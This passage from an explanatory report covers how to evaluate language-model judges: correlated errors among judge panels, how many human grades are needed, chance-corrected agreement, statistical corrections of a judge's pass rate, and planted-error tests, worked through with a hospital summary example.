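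All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. Some of these items may have no clear answer, but even on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. Weighting the judges by their accuracy barely helped, and asking them to reason before answering raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456.

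Newer and more accurate judges can share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each judge was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98 percent of the time, but it was right only 93.3 percent of the time because the errors had a correlation of 0.56. On a second dataset, about safety, the majority vote was right 68 percent of the time, below the judges' average of 71 percent.

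Judges from different model families can still make similar errors. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Family mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. The 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed each individual judge.

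Asking one judge repeatedly helps least. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the errors of repeated MiniMax verdicts correlated at 0.66 to 0.71, so any number of repeats would be worth at most about 1.5 independent votes. For Qwen3, the correlations were 0.94 or higher.

Counting each judge's vote as separate evidence can also produce false confidence about which system is better. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs give 1,000 votes but only 100 independent cases. Hossain and colleagues found that up to 28 percent of their comparisons were statistically significant when they treated the votes as independent but not when they counted each pair once.

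### Why consensus can be wrong

Some methods train judges to agree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, had ten models judge one another's answers and rated the models with Elo, a chess rating system in which a win raises a rating and a loss lowers it. They then used a small neural network to adjust how much each verdict counted, partly according to how closely the two answers being compared resembled the judge's own answer to the same prompt. They trained the network without human labels, to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all ten.

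On 100 new prompts, UDA raised the judges' average correlation with human rankings from 0.651 to 0.812. But the unadjusted average of all ten judges had a correlation of 0.89. An evaluator who already has ten sets of verdicts would do better to average them, and UDA is more useful for improving a single judge.

When the researchers removed the information about the judge's own answers, the judges agreed with each other even more, but their correlation with people fell to 0.510. The paper calls this a "false consensus" and warns that the method may reinforce any bias that most judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

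Mukherjee and colleagues tested how far a larger panel can make up for such shared preferences. For answers in Indian languages, they compared both the judges' scores and a third person's scores with the average score of two people. They report the results as angles, which the table converts to approximate correlations. The column for an unlimited panel is projected from the results for one to five judges.

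| Criterion | One judge | Two judges | Five judges | Unlimited panel | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the task's requirements | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Contains no hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Uses natural language | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

For task requirements, two judges matched the people better than another person did. For the other two criteria, even an unlimited panel is projected to fall short of one person, though the gap for hallucinations is too small to mean much because the projection comes from only five judges. The stronger finding is that each extra judge adds little. Averaging removes the judges' individual quirks but leaves the standard they have in common, which people only partly share.

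A jury whose members agree with each other can also be stricter than human experts. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed closely about the quality of other models' diagnoses but was consistently stricter than panels of medical experts. The researchers used 300 expert scores to calibrate the jury. Calibration can correct scores that are consistently too low, but it can't correct for an error that every judge overlooks, such as a wrong dose.

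### Choosing members and using their disagreements

Choosing the most accurate judges may produce a panel whose members make mostly the same errors. Suppose the hospital has 200 human-graded summaries, and its two best judges are wrong on 20 and 22 of them, including 18 in common. Any three-judge panel that includes both and decides by majority vote is wrong on at least those 18. The panel may do better if the hospital instead combines the best judge with two weaker ones that are each wrong on 30. If each pair of judges shares five errors and no error is common to all three, the majority is wrong on 15.

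Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found panels of judges that were more diverse and slightly more accurate than panels of the most accurate judges. They started with the five or seven most accurate of 32 models and replaced at most two. The best replacements increased a measure of the panel's diversity by 25 to 56 percent and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The removed models were among the six most accurate, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. But the study compared thousands of panels on the same items it used to measure the gains, so some of the small accuracy gain may be luck.

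Adding diversity does not always make up for using less accurate judges. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the panel's effective votes doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. Its majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, up from 90.0 percent but below the three-model panel's 93.3 percent. On the safety dataset, however, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3 percent. The hospital would have to test its candidate panels, and a single judge, on its own graded summaries.

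Disagreement between judges can help people decide which items to check. Kohli's panel was right on 90.9 percent of the items where all nine judges agreed and 63.1 percent of the others. *AsymmetryZero* records disagreements for each criterion, so a clinician could see whether the judges split over a dose or over the writing. *InvisibleBench* collects several safety verdicts from a single judge and treats a split among them as a sign that a person should review the case.

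In Kohli's test, however, the judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items. A reviewer who read all of those, about two thirds of the material, would have found about 251 of the panel's 280 mistakes. The reviewer would have missed the other 29 or so, because all nine judges made the same mistake on those items.

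## How much human checking is needed, and what can it establish?

People can find the mistakes that all the judges share only by grading outputs that no judge has flagged. Grading a summary takes ten minutes, so the hospital can grade some of its 1,000 summaries but probably not all. What it learns depends on how many it grades, how it picks them and how good its graders are.

### What a small sample can rule out

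Suppose clinicians grade 100 randomly chosen summaries and find no errors. If a share p of all summaries were faulty, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is about 5 percent when p is 3 percent. So the hospital can be 95 percent confident only that p is below about 3 percent, which still allows for about 30 faulty summaries among the 1,000.

For a sample with no errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of summaries graded. Lowering it to 1 percent requires grading about 300 summaries, or 50 hours of a clinician's time, and lowering it to 0.1 percent requires about 3,000. The size of the whole collection hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so 300 grades would also be enough for a collection of 100,000 summaries.

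If the clinicians find 5 errors in 100 summaries, the true rate probably lies between 1.6 and 11 percent. That range is too wide to tell a fairly safe system from a poor one. Fewer summaries are enough to recognize a very bad system. If 8 of 20 random summaries are faulty, the true rate is very likely above 19 percent, and the hospital can reject the system without grading more.

### Which outputs to grade

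In a simple random sample, every summary has the same chance of selection, so the share of summaries with errors in the sample estimates the share in the whole collection. But because errors are rare, clinicians spend most of their time reading good summaries.

A stratified sample divides the summaries into groups and samples each group at its own rate. Take the judge from the first section, which flagged 60 of the 1,000 summaries and passed 940. Clinicians might grade half of the flagged summaries and a tenth of the others. Suppose they find 15 errors among 30 flagged summaries and 2 among 94 that the judge passed. Each graded summary in the flagged group stands for 2 summaries, and each one in the other group stands for 10, so the estimated total is

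15 × 2 + 2 × 10 = 50 faulty summaries, or 5 percent

Without these weights, 17 errors in 124 graded summaries would suggest an error rate of 14 percent. The estimate also depends heavily on the 2 errors the judge missed. Because there are only 2, the number of faulty summaries among the 940 could be anywhere from a few to about 70. If the hospital cares most about errors the judge misses, it should grade more of the summaries the judge passed.

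The hospital could also send clinicians only the summaries on which several judges disagree. The clinicians would probably find more errors per hour, but they would never see a summary on which the judges agree. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, warns that different models can agree because of a shared bias, and a sample of disagreements can't show how often this happens. Adding a random tenth of the summaries on which the judges agree would fix this, because every summary would then have a known, nonzero chance of selection. Complaints from doctors are also useful for finding errors, but they can't support an estimate of the overall error rate because nobody knows how likely a doctor is to notice and report an error.

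### Agreement when nearly everything is good

Suppose a group of hospitals has 100,000 summaries from one system, and its judge passes 88 percent of them. Clinicians grade a random sample of 200, with these results.

| Clinicians' grade | Judge passes | Judge flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Faulty | 24 | 16 | 40 |

The judge and the clinicians agree on 168 of the 200 summaries, or 84 percent. That sounds good, but a judge that passed everything would agree on 80 percent. Cohen's kappa, introduced earlier, corrects for this. If the judge passed 88 percent of summaries at random, it would agree with the clinicians by chance 0.88 × 0.80 + 0.12 × 0.20 = 72.8 percent of the time, so

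κ = (0.84 − 0.728) / (1 − 0.728) = 0.41

A judge that passes everything has a kappa of 0.

Kappa has its own weakness because it depends on how common errors are. This judge passes 95 percent of good summaries and 60 percent of faulty ones. If those rates stayed the same but 95 percent of the summaries were good, raw agreement would rise to 92 percent and kappa would fall to 0.30, although the judge would be no better or worse. The two pass rates describe the judge more directly than either agreement figure, and they show that it misses most faulty summaries.

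### Reliability figures that describe the texts

Some evaluators calculate a judge's reliability without any human grades, using coefficients from educational testing. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that such a coefficient may be a poor measure of the judge's reliability. KR-20, one of these coefficients, is high when answers that satisfy one item on a checklist tend to satisfy the others too. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists. He had constructed the answers himself, so he knew the correct verdict on every item. On the 180 answers with usable output, the judge was wrong on 4.7 percent of items. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts.

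A score of 0.52 therefore doesn't show that a judge is poor, because a perfect judge can get the same score. In Zhu's simulations, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality, even though the rate of mistakes stayed the same. Two related coefficients, which look like the probability of a correct pass-or-fail decision, were 0.54 to 0.68 and 0.75 to 0.85 for the perfect verdicts. Zhu also criticizes Choi and colleagues for treating a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge, because a good judge could fall below 0.7 when the answers are very similar.

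Zhu recommends calculating the same coefficient on the correct verdicts and reporting the two side by side. This requires human grades, and an evaluator who has those can calculate the judge's error rates, which are more useful. Zhu's judge accepted 10.4 percent of the items that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1 percent of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 mistakes, so a team would know which ones to rewrite. The experiment used only one judge, but the main argument is mathematical and doesn't depend on which model is the judge.

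### Could the judge take a clinician's place?

Error rates and kappa have no built-in threshold for deciding whether a judge is good enough. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a yes-or-no test of whether the judge agrees with a group of human graders about as well as a member of the group does. The test needs at least three graders and usually 50 to 100 items.

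Suppose clinicians A, B and C each grade the same 100 summaries. The test sets A aside and compares both A and the judge with B and C. The judge matches B and C at least as well as A does on 85 summaries, and A matches them at least as well as the judge does on 90, so A leads by 5 percentage points. The two numbers add up to more than 100 because a tie counts for both sides. Because the judge is cheaper, Calderon and colleagues allow it to trail by 20 points when the graders are experts, 15 when they are skilled and 10 when they are crowd workers. A's lead is far enough below 20 points that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, so the judge wins against A. The test then repeats the comparison for B and C, with a correction for making several comparisons. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the graders.

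Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. With a plain prompt, none passed on MT-Bench or on the SummEval news summaries. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o matched the majority vote 68 percent of the time and was at least as good as a randomly chosen expert on 77 percent of items, but it beat none of the three experts, because ties count in the experts' favor too. Adding four graded examples to the prompt helped on SummEval, where GPT-4o-mini then beat an average of 77 percent of the graders in repeated trials with three graders and 100 summaries. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

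A hospital should be careful about what a pass means, because an allowance of 20 points is generous when a mistake can harm a patient. The basic test can also pass a judge that detects no faults. If all three clinicians agree that 95 of 100 summaries are good and 5 are faulty, a judge that approves all 100 trails each clinician by only 5 points, well within the allowance. The SummEval results suggest the same problem. Mistral's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human scores, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o, yet Mistral ranked higher on the paper's measure for comparing judges. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to the uneven distribution of the grades and offer a version of the test that accounts for it.

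The test also uses the other graders as the standard. For discrete grades, the ideal judge under this test provably always predicts the majority vote, so a judge scores lower when it correctly identifies an error that all three clinicians missed.

Many organizations can't have the same people grade every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model judge can stand in for a human grader in that situation. The test repeatedly draws human grades for each item, replaces one of them with the judge's, and checks whether agreement within the mixed group is nearly as high as within the all-human group. About 100 items are often enough. Models passed in about half of the cases tested, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

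### Correcting the judge's pass rate

Even a judge that agrees fairly well with people can get the overall score wrong. *Judging the Judges*, by Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, compared thirteen judges with human graders and found that even the best gave scores up to 5 points away from the human scores. In the hospital group's example, the judge passes 88 percent of summaries, but clinicians found only 80 percent of their sample good.

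The judge's known error rates make it possible to correct the 88 percent. If θ is the true share of good summaries, the judge passes 95 percent of that share and 60 percent of the rest:

0.88 = 0.95 × θ + 0.60 × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which uses the share of good summaries that the judge passes (0.95) and the share of faulty ones that it flags (0.40):

θ = (0.88 + 0.40 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.40 − 1) = 0.28 / 0.35 = 80 percent

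Prediction-powered inference reaches the same figure in another way. Count a good grade or a pass as 1 and a faulty grade or a flag as 0, then subtract the judge's verdict from the clinicians' grade for each of the 200 summaries. The difference is −1 for the 24 faulty summaries that the judge passed, +1 for the 8 good ones that it flagged, and 0 for the rest. The average is (8 − 24)/200 = −0.08, and adding this to the judge's overall pass rate gives

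0.88 − 0.08 = 80 percent

The two methods give the same estimate because the judge passed 88 percent of both the sample and the full set of summaries. If it had passed 90 percent of all summaries but still 88 percent of the sample, Rogan–Gladen would give 86 percent and prediction-powered inference 82 percent. Rogan–Gladen divides by 0.35, so it multiplies any difference between the judge's pass rates on the sample and on all summaries by almost three.

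For prediction-powered inference, the variance of the estimate is

variance of the judge's verdicts / N + variance of the differences / n

where N is the number of summaries that only the judge graded and n is the number that people graded too. With N at about 100,000, the first part is negligible. The differences have a variance of 0.16 − 0.08² = 0.1536, and dividing by 200 gives 0.00077. The square root is 0.028, and 1.96 times that is 0.054, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 75 to 85 percent.

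This is hardly better than ignoring the judge. The clinicians' 200 grades alone give 80 percent, plus or minus 5.5 points, and adding the judge's 100,000 verdicts reduces the margin only to 5.4. Rogan–Gladen does worse, with an interval of about 68 to 92 percent, because its estimate that the judge flags 40 percent of faulty summaries comes from only 40 of them. But prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of the outputs it is estimating, while Rogan–Gladen works even if the graded summaries contain a different share of errors from the collection. An evaluator can therefore reuse error rates from another batch, provided the judge makes mistakes equally often on the new one.

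### When the judge treats two systems differently

Error rates measured on one system's outputs may not hold for another's. Suppose the hospital group also tests system B, which comes from the judge's own model. B's summaries are exactly as good as those of the original system, A, with 80 percent of them good. But the judge passes 75 percent of B's faulty summaries instead of 60 percent. It therefore passes 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 91 percent of B's summaries. If the evaluator corrects that figure with the error rates from system A, the result is

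(0.91 + 0.40 − 1) / 0.35 = 89 percent

The correction therefore widens a false lead from 3 points to 9. Subtracting A's average difference of 0.08 instead gives 83 percent, which leaves the 3-point lead unchanged. Pombal and colleagues found much larger differences in error rates than in this example when GPT-5 judged its own failed programming tests.

The remedy is to have people grade a sample of each system's summaries and to correct each system's score separately. With 200 grades per system, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 7.7 points, so this check can expose a large unfair advantage but can't show which of two similar systems is better. Grading both systems' summaries of the same patients usually narrows the margin, because hard cases then affect both.

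AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from a project at the National University of Singapore, reports good results from modelling each judge's error rates. Calibrated on five human-graded datasets, the method had a largest error of 1.2 percent, half that of the best combination of 14 models. This correction works well as long as the judge's error rates on new systems are similar to those on the systems used for calibration.

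Separate samples are still needed even when agreement is high. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge can agree with the truth 90 percent of the time and still give a score that is wrong by 10 points in either direction. Without further information, it can reliably rank only systems more than 20 points apart.

The paper also proves that a judge can rank models better than itself in exactly the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and its answers become the answer key. One model gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and another gets the same 80 plus 15 more, so their true scores are 85 and 95. But a model loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong, so the judge's key gives them 95 and 85. Real models don't match this pattern perfectly, but the paper shows that the ranking of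 ten leading models on a multiple-choice test changed greatly when Llama 3 70B, which was 79 percent accurate, supplied the answer key.

### How many human grades a judge can save

Prediction-powered inference has a tuned version that gives the judge's verdicts only as much weight as they deserve. With a very large number of verdicts, it makes each human grade worth

1 / (1 − r²)

ordinary grades, where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. In the hospital group's example, r is 0.43, so each grade counts as 1.23 and the 200 grades are worth about 246. The margin of error falls from 5.5 to 5.0 points.

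Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human grades needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge gives. This limit matters most for new models that may be better than any available judge. In their experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and on MT-Bench, they saw larger reductions only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The proof is for pass-or-fail scores, though a weaker version holds when the judge gives finer scores. A judge can do better than this limit if it has an advantage over the writer, which the patient's notes or a reference answer might provide.

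*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that accepts a little bias in exchange for a steadier estimate from a small sample. It estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but uses the human grades to restrict the error rates to plausible ranges. In the example, the judge flagged 16 of the 40 summaries that clinicians found faulty, so the method would assume that the judge flags between about 32 and 49 percent of all faulty summaries. Each range has a 75 percent chance of containing the true value. Narrower ranges make the estimate steadier but more likely to be consistently too high or too low.

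The method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9 percent compared with other methods that treat all outputs alike. A version that estimates the judge's error rates separately for different levels of its confidence reduced it by up to about 30 percent compared with the strongest alternative. Squared error is usually inversely proportional to the number of human grades, so a 30 percent reduction has the same effect as collecting roughly 43 percent more grades. This usefully reduces the number of grades needed from clinicians, though they still have to do most of the grading. The gains were largest when there were few human grades.

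### When the human graders are wrong

All of these corrections treat the human grades as correct. If the clinicians miss a quarter of the faulty summaries, the true fault rate is about 27 percent, not the 20 percent they marked. The corrected figure of 80 percent good should then be about 73 percent. Collecting more verdicts from the judge or more grades from the same clinicians would not reveal the error.

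*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that human preferences are a weaker standard than researchers tend to assume. People overlook subtle errors in long answers and may favour an answer that confirms something false they already believe. In one well-known set of comparisons, people agreed with each other 66 percent of the time, about the same as the 63 percent for MT-Bench with ties included. When Feng and colleagues applied their own consistency measure to people, up to a third of verdicts on complex tasks failed it. The best judges they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, failed in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. These results weaken the case for settling every disagreement in favour of the human, although a consistent judge can still be wrong.

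Fluent writing can mislead people as well as models, as the surface cues in public sets of human votes suggest. A clinician who reads a well-organized summary may assume its author checked the doses. Asking graders to compare every dose with the notes before they give an overall grade makes this less likely.

Grading is also tiring. In Feng and colleagues' test, 20 graduate-level researchers took an average of 7.3 minutes to compare two answers from a mixed group of models, and 10.4 minutes when the same model had written both. At about 10 minutes each, grading 200 hospital summaries would take about 33 hours. If a clinician grades system A's summaries in the morning and system B's late in the afternoon, fatigue may look like a difference in quality. The hospital should therefore mix the two systems' summaries and hide which system wrote each one. Having clinicians regrade a few summaries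 some days later shows how consistent they are.

More labels can't easily make up for a lack of expertise. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* advises that 30 labels from a specialist are far better than 300 from people without the relevant knowledge. This is sensible if, for example, the non-specialists can't recognize a dangerous combination of drugs, because all 300 labels may miss it. But a specialist who finds no errors in 30 summaries can rule out only error rates above about 10 percent. The guide also notes that a judge tuned to one expert inherits that person's biases, while a second expert at least makes disagreements visible.

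Graders can disagree without either being wrong. One clinician may want a summary to mention a childhood illness, and another may consider it clutter. If the instructions don't settle the question, the hospital can clarify them and have the affected summaries graded again. If reasonable experts still differ, the hospital should keep the individual grades, because a majority vote would hide the disagreement. Calderon and colleagues point out that a language-model judge is less likely to pass their test when people disagree, so a failed test can alert researchers to unclear guidelines or a subjective task.

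Different experts would also give somewhat different results, as *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions graded by experts, acknowledges. It also acknowledges that adding new models becomes impractical once the original experts are no longer available. A hospital that plans to compare systems over several years should keep some old summaries for new graders to regrade.

### Planting errors

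There may be too few real errors to measure how many a judge misses. A planted-error test solves this by adding known errors. The hospital takes 60 summaries that clinicians have carefully approved, changes one dose in a copy of each, and has the judge grade all 120. If it flags 45 of the altered copies and 3 of the originals, it catches 75 percent of the planted errors and raises false alarms on 5 percent of good summaries. Separate sets of altered summaries for missing allergies, reversed negations and lost hedges would show which kinds of error it tends to miss.

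The hospital can also use the same copies to test the clinicians. If it slips 40 into their ordinary work and they catch 30, they are missing about a quarter of such errors, and the hospital can take that into account when it uses their grades.

A planted-error test can't estimate how common errors are, because the hospital decided how many to plant. It may also make the judge look better than it is. A changed dose, for example, may contradict another sentence in the same summary, while a real mistake is often repeated throughout the text. A perfect result has the same limits as a clean random sample. A judge that catches all 60 planted errors could still miss about 5 percent of similar errors.

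*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools serve millions of teachers, reduced its judges' false alarms and used artificial examples of severe failures to check that the judges still caught them. At first, only 0.6 percent of the judges' flags pointed to real problems. This can happen even with a fairly accurate judge when problems are rare. If 1 message in 10,000 is harmful and the judge wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, about 99 percent of its flags are false alarms. MagicSchool softened its rubrics, chose a suitable model for each judge and required repeated runs to agree before raising a flag. The share of flags that were correct rose to 49 percent, and all 21 judges still caught every artificial failure. Because those examples were all severe, the test can't establish whether the softer rubrics now let milder problems through.

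Ready-made tools can help with such tests. RAND, a research organization, released one in February 2026. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a response to known weaknesses of language-model judges, such as sensitivity to prompts and a preference for long answers.

Google's guidance from October 2026, as described in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), suggests a broader audit. An evaluator should score the same output several times. If the scores vary widely, the rubric may be too vague. The evaluator should also compare the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement, and use more than one judge. Separate judges can each grade a single criterion, and at least two different models should grade the same output.

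The checks Google recommends are a reasonable minimum, but repeated scoring can't reveal a constant bias, and kappa changes with the share of faulty outputs. Google also suggests that comparing models can reveal a decline in evaluation quality without immediate human review. This works as long as the models don't decline in the same way or miss the same errors. A hospital that follows the guidance should therefore also plant errors in some summaries to test the judges, and have people keep grading a random sample of the summaries that all the judges approve.

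### What to report

A reader can't interpret a score without knowing which quality it is meant to measure and how the evaluator checked it. For the hospital group, a useful report would define a good summary and give the total number of summaries, how many of them clinicians graded, and how the hospital chose those. It would also say who the graders were, whether they knew which system had written each summary, and how often they disagreed. If the group used some of the grades to improve the system or the judge's instructions, the report should say so.

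The report should describe the judge just as carefully. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that changing the judge can change the scores even when the outputs stay the same, so the report should give the judge's exact version, instructions and settings, and anything it was given besides the summary. It should also state whether the judge is related to any of the systems. For pairwise judging, it should list reversals separately from ties.

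Zhu recommends reporting the judge's false-accept and false-reject rates, both overall and for each checklist item. Counts are better than percentages alone, because "24 of 40" shows how little evidence there is. A report that compares systems needs to give these counts for each one.

In the worked example, the judge passed 88 percent of 100,000 summaries. In a random sample of 200, it passed 152 of the 160 that clinicians considered good and 24 of the 40 they considered faulty. The corrected estimate is that 80 percent of the summaries are good, with a 95 percent interval of 75 to 85 percent, assuming the clinicians' grades are right.
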